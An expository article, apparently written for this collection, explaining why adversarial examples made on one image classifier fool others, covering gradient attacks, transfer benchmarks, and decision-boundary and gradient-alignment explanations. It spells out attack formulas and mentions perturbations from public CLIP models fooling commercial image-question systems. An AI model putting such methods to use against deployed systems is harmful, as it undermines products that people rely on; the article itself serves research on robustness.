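# Why adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers

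## What transfer is, and what would count as a cause of it

An image altered to fool one image classifier tends to fool others too, including classifiers with a different design and different training images. This tendency is called adversarial transfer. Researchers have known about it for more than a decade but do not agree on why it happens. It allows an attacker who cannot look inside a system to prepare an altered image on their own model and then send it to the system.

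### Classifiers, gradients and two attacks

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many experiments, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. An image classifier takes such a list, x, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the ten digits or the thousand categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the parameters θ, are set during training. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest one.

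The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. It is small when the network gives y a high probability and large when it gives y a low one. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The result, one number per pixel, is the input gradient, ∇ₓL.

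An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the model misclassifies although a person would still give it the original label of x. The change δ is called the perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed for it, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, size is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel can change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a big change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

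Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation: among all perturbations within the budget, find the one that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

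x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient gets brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever would raise the loss. In the best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, made GoogLeNet classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

A single step trusts the gradient at x to hold all the way out to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

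x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π projects the image back into the budget if a step takes it outside. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier assigns any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong class and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

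### One transfer test, step by step

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred published attacks under common settings, using a typical procedure. They take 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with known labels and choose a source model, usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image). The attack may change each pixel value by at most 16/255 (a limit under the ℓ∞ norm), about a sixteenth of the full brightness range. It takes ten steps of 1.6/255, using only the source model's gradients. They then give the altered images to a target model and count how many it mislabels.

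The plain iterative attack runs projected gradient descent starting from the clean photograph. When the attack targets ResNet-50, that network mislabels 99.6% of the resulting images. VGG-16, another convolutional network, mislabels 36.5% of them. ViT, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, mislabels 7.5%.

Studies use different denominators to calculate the transfer rate. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples, so a photograph that the target would have mislabelled anyway counts as a success. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a target classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 8 of those 80 while the other 20 stay wrong. The transfer rate is 28% by the first method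 and 10% by the second.

This probably matters in the benchmark. One of its targets is an adversarially trained network, whose training set included adversarial examples so that it would resist them. The gradient-based attacks' rates range from 7.5% to 68.4% on ViT, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained network. The high minimum and narrow range suggest that much of each rate comes from photographs the network gets wrong without any attack.

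### From the discovery to current rates

Goodfellow and colleagues credit the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who had found adversarial examples in deep networks with a slower optimisation method and then tried them on other networks. Many still worked on networks with a different architecture and on networks trained on a disjoint set of images. The disjoint case was surprising because, if an adversarial example exploited a quirk that one network had learned from its particular training images, it should not have fooled a network trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues added that when different models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often agree on the wrong class.

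Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer in other kinds of model as well as neural networks. They split the MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained five kinds of model on each: neural networks, logistic regression (a weighted sum of pixels), support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. For each of the 25 models, they made 10,000 adversarial examples, tuning the attack until that model misclassified nearly all of them, and counted how many of the 10,000 also fooled the other models of the same kind. The rate was above 94% for every pair of logistic regression models and at least 49% for every pair of neural networks. Adversarial examples transferred less often within the other three kinds, but some still did in each.

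A second experiment trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and tested transfer between kinds. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest target, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source. The attack on decision trees produced perturbations about a tenth as large as the other attacks did, so its results are not comparable with theirs. The perturbation budgets for the neural networks, 0.25 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, were several times what researchers now allow on photographs. Digits stay legible under such changes because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

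The five disjoint training sets shared no images, but they all came from the same collection, with the same digit classes and the same preparation. The experiment therefore shows that transfer doesn't require the models to share training images. Shared statistics of the data could still explain it.

It was still unclear whether these results would hold for large networks and natural photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples also transferred widely in that setting, but targeted examples made with existing methods rarely kept their target label on other models. Targeted examples transferred much more often when they were made by attacking several source models at once.

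The rates have since risen a lot. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues, all with ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. Each figure is the percentage of all adversarial examples that the model mislabels or, for targeted attacks, assigns to the chosen class. Inception-v3 is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
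| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| L2T | 99.5 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| L2T, targeted | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |
| OPS, targeted | 84.4 | 19.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 24.8 |

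Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next. L2T searches at every step for a good combination of image transformations, and OPS accumulates gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. The targeted runs use 300 steps instead of ten. In the first two rows, going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the source model but lowers it on every target model.

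Adversarial examples also transfer to deployed products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models, which match images with text, to make perturbations, and measured success rates of 22–100% across six commercial systems that answer questions about images.

An explanation of transfer must account for several facts. Adversarial examples transfer between models with different architectures and training sets, but less well when the attacker aims for a particular wrong class. Some fool only the model they were made on. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of examples made on an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of examples made on the adversarially trained one. *Understanding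 Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which compares image classifiers with language and vision-language models, argues that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal activations transfer only if the two models' activations have a similar geometry.

### Correlation, common cause, mediator, intervention

Much of the research on transfer measures some property of two models, or of a perturbation, and finds that it correlates with the transfer rate. How much we can conclude from such a correlation depends on a few distinctions, which an invented example about cows illustrates.

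Suppose a team trains pairs of classifiers to recognise farm and desert animals. Some pairs learn from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, and others learn from photographs with mixed backgrounds. In some pairs, both classifiers label a cow on a beach "camel", and in those pairs both also tend to label an empty meadow "cow". These two errors are correlated across the pairs.

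Reliance on background colour is the common cause of the meadow answer and the beach mistake, and the meadow answer does not itself produce the beach mistake. The team can check this with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one factor while the others are held fixed as far as possible. When they add a rule that returns "no animal" for any picture without an animal, the meadow answers disappear but the beach mistakes continue as before.

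The lopsided photographs cause the reliance on background colour, which in turn causes the mistake. That makes the reliance a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. To test for a mediator, the team can keep the same photographs and block the step, for instance by greying out every background before the image reaches a classifier. If the beach mistake goes away, the photographs were causing it through the reliance on background colour.

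Training on similar data could make two networks similar in some measured way and also make adversarial examples transfer between them, without the similarity causing the transfer. But the similarity could also be a mediator, meaning that the shared data produces the similarity and the similarity in turn produces transfer. In that case the similarity is a real cause, so pointing to shared training data does not by itself rule out a proposed mechanism. Testing the mechanism requires changing it and seeing whether the transfer rate changes.

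Neural networks are convenient for testing causes of transfer because an experimenter can retrain them at will. But retraining a network on different images changes its gradients, decision boundaries and internal activations all at once. Such an experiment can show that the training data affect transfer without showing which of these changes is responsible.

Comparisons between published attacks have the same weakness. MEF, the gradient-based attack with the best average in the benchmark, searches for regions where the loss is flat. It also samples gradients from many neighbouring points, which the plain iterative attack does not do, so its lead over that attack does not show which ingredient caused it.

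### Three questions

Why adversarial examples exist, why they transfer at all, and why some transfer better than others are different questions, and surveys usually keep them apart. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists hypotheses about existence and about transfer under separate headings, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) separates where transferability comes from and what affects it. Research papers often conflate the questions and so use evidence for an answer to one to support an answer to another.

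Why adversarial examples exist is a question about a single model. Goodfellow and colleagues answer it with a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixels. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, weights of ±0.01 and ε = 0.25, the score shifts by 1.96, whereas changing one pixel would shift it by 0.0025. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

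That argument covers only one model, and two models can both have adversarial examples without any transferring between them. For example, a second classifier could also have weights of ±0.01, with signs that match the first classifier's on 392 pixels and oppose them on the other 392. It would be exactly as vulnerable as the first, but to a different perturbation. The perturbation made for the first classifier would not change the second's score, because the effects of the two halves cancel.

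To explain why adversarial examples transfer as well as why they exist, Goodfellow and colleagues add the premise that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce, and therefore resemble each other. They tested this on MNIST by making adversarial examples on a deep network and showing them to two shallow models. One was linear up to its final conversion into probabilities. The other was a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points. When the deep network and the shallow model being compared with it both misclassified an example, the linear model chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time.

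The gap between those figures fits the hypothesis. But 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for a model so unlike a linear one, given that there are nine wrong digits to choose from. Some of that agreement may come from the digits themselves, since almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

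More recent work also treats the existence of adversarial examples and their transfer as separate questions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) raise both in the opening sentence of *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They attribute existence to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In synthetic settings where they controlled the amount of superposition, it was enough to make a network vulnerable. Explaining transfer requires the further claim that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also intervenes on superposition, but its causal conclusion covers only existence.

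The third question is about differences in degree. In the benchmark, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 transfer to ViT 7.5% of the time with the plain iterative attack and 90.6% with OPS, using the same photographs and the same budget. The similarities between the two networks were the same in both runs, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference, which must come from which perturbation each attack finds.

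Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from many random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. An attacker who looks only at the source model's loss therefore has almost no reason to prefer one perturbation over another, even though a second model may respond to them quite differently.

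The choice of source model also affects the transfer rate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained source models tend to transfer more broadly than those from ordinary ones, and that closely related architectures, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, can show strong transfer without adversarial training. These findings can help an attacker raise the transfer rate, but they don't explain why separately trained networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations.

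## The view that models share decision boundaries

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. The regions meet at surfaces called decision boundaries, where the classifier's two highest scores are equal. An untargeted attack succeeds when it moves an image out of the region with the correct label. According to the earliest explanation of transfer, models trained for the same task compute roughly the same function from images to labels, so their boundaries lie in roughly the same places. A step that goes some distance past one model's boundary therefore also crosses the other's.

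### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues reached this view from their account of linear classifiers, in which many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score. In a linear model, any perturbation with a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the loss, so adversarial examples fill a broad region of input space if the perturbations can be large enough. To check this on a neural network, they moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction and recorded the score of each digit. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of step sizes. If adversarial examples lay only in tiny isolated pockets, they would transfer only if a second model had pockets in the same places.

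Goodfellow and colleagues also assume that neural networks resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. They reason that a learning algorithm that works on new images must find about the same weights from different samples of the same data, so separately trained networks should be vulnerable to similar perturbations. They also trained twelve MNIST networks from different random seeds and combined them into one classifier. Its error rate was 91.1% on images perturbed to fool all twelve networks, and still 87.9% on images perturbed to fool only one of them.

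For linear classifiers, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that a shared direction must exist. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a training set that some linear classifier separates perfectly. Let w\* be the weights of the separator that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A standard result expresses them as a weighted sum of training images, w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and offset b, that also labels the whole training set correctly. For some γ > 0, every training image satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ, and so

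w·w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

Inserting b changes nothing because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. So w\* points partly the same way as the w of every separator. Moving an image in the direction −yw\* therefore lowers the correct label's score in all of these classifiers, and a long enough step makes them all misclassify it. Charles and colleagues extended the proof to pairs of linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source, where a single direction works against both classifiers on most of the training images. They also extended it to a restricted class of two-layer networks.

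The theorem does not guarantee that the step is short, because its definition of an adversarial direction allows a step of any length that changes the label. For example, moving a picture of a 3 far enough towards the average 7 will change the label in every good classifier, as it should. The proof shows that the classifiers share a direction, but the small size of adversarial perturbations needs another explanation, such as the large number of pixels.

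Real networks may not be linear enough for the argument. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into pieces and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. It found that the two images lay in different pieces and that the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This is stronger evidence against a strict reading of the linear hypothesis, under which both images should lie in the same piece, than against a loose one, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. Models can also share decision boundaries without being linear, because two curved boundaries can coincide.

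### Slices through the boundaries of ImageNet networks

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* examined the boundaries directly. Yanpei Liu and three co-authors tested five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made by optimisation on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples made another network output the chosen label only 0% to 4% of the time. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, whereas current benchmarks usually allow no pixel to change by more than 16. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 were enough to fool the source model but transferred poorly.

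Researchers plotted how five networks labeled a two-dimensional slice of the image space around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the direction of VGG-16's loss gradient, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. In each network, the correct label covered a limited area around the original photograph, and the outlines of the five areas nearly matched. Along the gradient direction, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets.

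This pattern would explain why untargeted examples transfer better than targeted ones. An untargeted example only has to leave the area of the correct label, whose outline the networks share, while a targeted example has to land in one particular region beyond it, where the networks differ. The slice had one exception to the shared outline, a small hole in VGG-16's area where only VGG-16 mislabelled the image. An adversarial example inside that hole would not transfer to the other networks.

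When the team attacked four networks together and tested the images on the fifth, the fifth network gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, though the perturbations were somewhat larger. In a slice of input space along one such perturbation, the four attacked networks had overlapping regions for the target label, and ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a smaller region with almost the same centre. So the networks shared target regions, but attacks on a single network had rarely found them. Later attacks found them using only one source network. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a separate network to produce the perturbations and reached a 47.07% success rate when it used VGG-19 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. The early rates near zero were therefore due more to the attacks than to differences between the networks' boundaries.

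The slices are suggestive, but each shows only one plane around one photograph, in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. The same team also found that the loss gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to each other. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that perturbations align with weights the models share. The finding also raises a question for the gradient-based account of transfer.

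### Counting adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used measurements rather than pictures. They first estimated how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of one image would fool a model, reasoning that larger adversarial regions are more likely to overlap between models.

The method starts from the loss gradient g at the image and looks for perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k, each with ℓ2 norm at most ε, that should each raise the loss by at least γ. If the loss is close to linear near the image, this means rᵢ·g ≥ γ. A step of length ε along the gradient would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so each perturbation must achieve at least the fraction α = γ/(ε‖g‖) of that increase, which requires a cosine of at least α with g. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions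 add up to at most 1, so k can be no larger than 1/α². The largest possible k is therefore 1/α² rounded down to a whole number, or the number of pixels if that is smaller. An attacker can reach it by choosing directions that all make the same angle with g. For example, if a step of length ε/5 along the gradient would raise the loss by γ, then α is 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried the perturbations on real models, using MNIST and perturbations of length up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations that fooled a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. An average of 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper network, and the often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions comes from this result. When they drew random perturbations of the same length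 from the space these directions span, 99% fooled the first network and 89% fooled the second.

The figure of 25 for MNIST depends on the perturbation budget and, heavily, on the models. According to the formula, doubling the budget quadruples the number of directions as long as the linear approximation holds. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions worked on the source and only 2.24 transferred, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The experiment does show that the shared region is broad, since an attacker can miss the best direction by a wide angle and still fool both models.

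More recent measurements support the idea that the adversarial region is broad, at least within a single network. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for boundary points without relying on a linear approximation. For each of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. This fits poorly with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* had also reported that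 robustness and linearity go together.

### Measuring the gap between two boundaries

Two models may each have a broad region without those regions overlapping, so Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. From each test image, they moved in a straight line until the first model's label changed, and called the length of that line the minimum distance. They then repeated this along the same line with the second model. The difference between the two lengths is the inter-boundary distance.

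Each line led from an input towards an adversarial example, the nearest test input of another class, or a random point that the model put in another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST or on a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless. For most pairs of models and all three kinds of line, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. Adversarial directions from the support vector machine were an exception, because the gaps between the boundaries were much larger.

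For a pair of ordinary MNIST networks, the average gap between their decision boundaries in the adversarial direction was 0.32. It rose to 0.63 when the target model was adversarially trained. The source model's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, so a perturbation of about 2.27 would typically cross both boundaries even with the larger gap. The attack allowed perturbations of up to 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the perturbations transfer because they go past the source model's boundary by more than the gap to the target's.

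The agreement along the other two kinds of line is perhaps the best evidence for the boundary view. A match only in adversarial directions could be a by-product of the method used to find those directions, but the models also had similar boundaries along lines between two ordinary images, which involve no attack.

Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations without a source model. To test classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, they shifted each digit by 4 units along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, away from its own class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one (which also uses products of pairs of pixels), and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. It fell less for a convolutional network, from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the shifted digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

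### Two vulnerable models without transfer

These results suggest the strong hypothesis that adversarial examples will transfer between any two vulnerable models that are accurate on the same task. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample by changing the data.

One experiment began with a linear and a quadratic model, both more than 98% accurate at telling 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of a 3 and the same sign in images of a 7. The sign of their product therefore gave the label perfectly, while neither pixel did so alone. The linear model could only add up weighted pixels, not multiply them, so it kept using the shape of the digit. The quadratic model could compute the product and learned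 to use it.

Both models trained on the altered images remained vulnerable to small perturbations. An ordinary gradient attack on the shape of the digit fooled the linear model. Changing the signs of the central pixels so that their product changed sign fooled the quadratic model. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

This experiment is a fairly clean intervention. It kept the task, the two types of model and nearly all of the pixels the same, and the transfer disappeared. This refutes the strong hypothesis, because it shows that a shared task and shared vulnerability are not enough for transfer. The result is consistent with the boundary view, which predicts no transfer when two models' boundaries differ. Here the models gave nearly all of the training images the same labels, but their boundaries ran in different directions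 between those images. It remains uncertain how often natural data allow two accurate models to differ so much, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset does.

### Asymmetric transfer

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) raised another objection in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Similarity between two decision boundaries is symmetric, but transfer is often much stronger in one direction. They tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all of their models classified correctly, using a five-step attack with a perturbation budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 15.9%. Between VGG-13 and VGG-16, the rates were 90.7% and 91.1%. Wu and colleagues concluded that boundary similarity cannot be the whole explanation, so they also considered the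 smoothness of the source model's loss.

The objection works against a single overall similarity score, but two fixed boundaries can still produce asymmetric transfer. Suppose that, starting from some image, A's boundary is 2 units away in one direction and 6 units away in a second, while B's is 3 units away in the first direction and 1.5 in the second. An attack on either model moves 4 units in the direction where that model's boundary is nearest. The attack on A therefore moves in the first direction and crosses both boundaries, while the attack on B moves in the second and crosses only B's. The gap between the boundaries in each direction is the same whichever model is attacked, but the examples transfer only from A to B.

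So the boundary view is compatible with asymmetric transfer, but it does not predict which direction will be stronger. In Charles and colleagues' theory, the shared adversarial direction for two-layer networks also works on linear classifiers, while the one for linear classifiers need not work on the networks. They suggested that perturbations transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where 64.4% of examples made on a classifier with no hidden layers fooled a network with eight, against 31.2% in the reverse direction. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the theorem concerns a specially constructed direction and an ordinary attack may find a different one.

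### Is the boundary explanation true by definition?

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, defended the boundary explanation against the asymmetry objection by considering one adversarial example at a time. An example x′, made from an image x, fools the target model exactly when one of the target's boundaries separates x from x′. This condition does not depend on how similar the two models are overall, so the symmetry of similarity is not a problem for the explanation. They concluded that transfer depends solely on the boundaries of the two models.

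This is correct but explains very little by itself. A boundary is by definition the place where the label changes, so "x′ crosses a boundary of the target" only restates "the target gives x′ a different label". The statement would also hold for random noise, or for the linear and quadratic models whose adversarial examples did not transfer. To explain transfer, the boundary view needs a further claim about where the boundaries of separately trained models lie. Katzir and Elovici attributed the positions of these boundaries to the training data, the learning algorithm and luck, and their experiments provide some evidence about luck.

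One experiment used a source network and 100 target networks, all trained on MNIST with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. Each of 1,000 test images was used to make 100 adversarial examples that lay just beyond the source network's boundary. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets. With VGG-19 networks and 100 images from CIFAR-10, the average was 36%. These rates tended to vary much less among examples made from the same image than between images. On MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.02 within an image and 0.18 overall.

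Such low rates between near-identical networks are roughly what we would expect from Tramèr and colleagues' distances, though they may seem to count against shared boundaries. These examples barely crossed the first network's boundary, so they would often fall short of the second's if the two boundaries were close together but not identical.

Katzir and Elovici also report a result that is harder to explain by shared boundaries. They tried the same MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. The average transfer rate was 74%, compared with 8% for convolutional networks. A random forest is surely less similar to a convolutional network than another convolutional network is, so if transfer depended on similarity, the forests' rate should have been lower. More likely, the forests' boundaries lie so close to the images that almost any perturbation crosses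 them. If so, a transfer rate can be high because the target is easy to fool, even if its boundary is not in the same place as the source's.

A fair test therefore has to measure similarity separately from transfer. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) did this for sets of models that fit the same data about equally well, measuring similarity as the percentage of matching predictions on the original data. As the attack on the best model grew stronger, the models that did best on the attacked data were increasingly dissimilar to the best model. For linear models, the paper also proves a direct relation between similarity and transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the image classifiers are adversarially sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently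 positive between adversarially trained ones, and transfer was also stronger between the adversarially trained ones. Both results link similarity with transfer, but neither explains why separately trained models would be similar.

### The same function with different internals

If transfer depends on the functions that models compute, their internal workings should matter only through those functions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* turns this into a proof. Let a network first convert an image x into a representation φ(x), a list of H activations, and then compute its output as a weighted sum, f(x) = w·φ(x). Now build a second network from it with any invertible matrix Q. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its output weights are Qᵀw. If an attacker adds δ to the pixels, the second network's output is

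(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w·φ(x + δ)

The matrices cancel, leaving exactly the first network's output. Every pixel attack on one network therefore has the same effect on the other, even though their activations may be very different.

An attack on the hidden layer is different. Suppose the attacker adds δ directly to the activations. The first network's output changes by w·δ. The second network's output changes by

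(Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ)

and here nothing cancels. As a simple case, suppose the first network's output depends only on its first activation, and the second network stores the same quantity in its second activation. Raising the first activation changes the first network's output and does nothing to the second's. A pixel change avoids this problem because it passes through each network's own encoding.

To find how much of a hidden-layer attack survives, suppose that Q is a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given ℓ2 length on the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second is

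R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a uniformly random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average of R² is 1/H. This is also the variance of R, because its mean is 0. For a layer of 512 activations, R is typically about 0.04 in size, and half the time the attack pushes the output in the opposite direction to the one intended. By the paper's bound on large values, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

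The team made the same comparison between pixel and hidden-layer attacks on ten ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy with different random seeds. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign them all to a chosen wrong class. They optimised it against one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on others. When they perturbed the pixels, the success rate on the new networks was similar to the rate on the source networks or slightly lower. When they perturbed a hidden layer, the attack worked on the source networks but transferred little or not at all. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the networks' activations have not yet diverged much there. Neither larger perturbations nor more source networks seemed to help hidden-layer attacks transfer.

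The pixel budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If these are fractions of the full brightness range, the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest would let an attacker replace the whole image. Some perturbations this large may transfer simply because they draw recognisable features of the target class. Even so, the contrast with hidden layers shows that transfer through pixels does not require two networks to arrange their activations in the same way.

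The proof assumes that the two networks give the same output for every possible input, including images unlike any in the training data. The low transfer rates between Katzir and Elovici's near-identical networks show that real networks do not meet this condition.

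## The view that aligned gradients and smooth losses drive transfer

A gradient attack moves an image in the direction that raises the source model's loss fastest. If the target model's loss also rises quickly in that direction, the image should approach the target's decision boundary too. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image. According to the gradient-based view, adversarial examples transfer when the gradients are aligned and the losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change little over the length of the perturbation.

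### Where the cosine comes from

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the role of the cosine from a linear approximation. Let g_s be the source model's loss gradient at an image x, and g_t the target's. If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss at the altered image is approximately

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ·g_t

The attacker does not know g_t, so they choose δ to raise the source's loss instead. With a budget of ε under the ℓ2 norm, the best choice in the same approximation is a step of length ε along the source's gradient:

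δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖

Inserting this δ into the first formula gives a rise of ε(g_s·g_t)/‖g_s‖ in the target's loss. An attacker with access to the target would step along g_t and raise the loss by ε‖g_t‖. Dividing the transferred increase by the direct one gives

(g_s·g_t) / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_t‖) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A transferred attack with a cosine of 0.5, for example, gains half as much loss as a direct attack.

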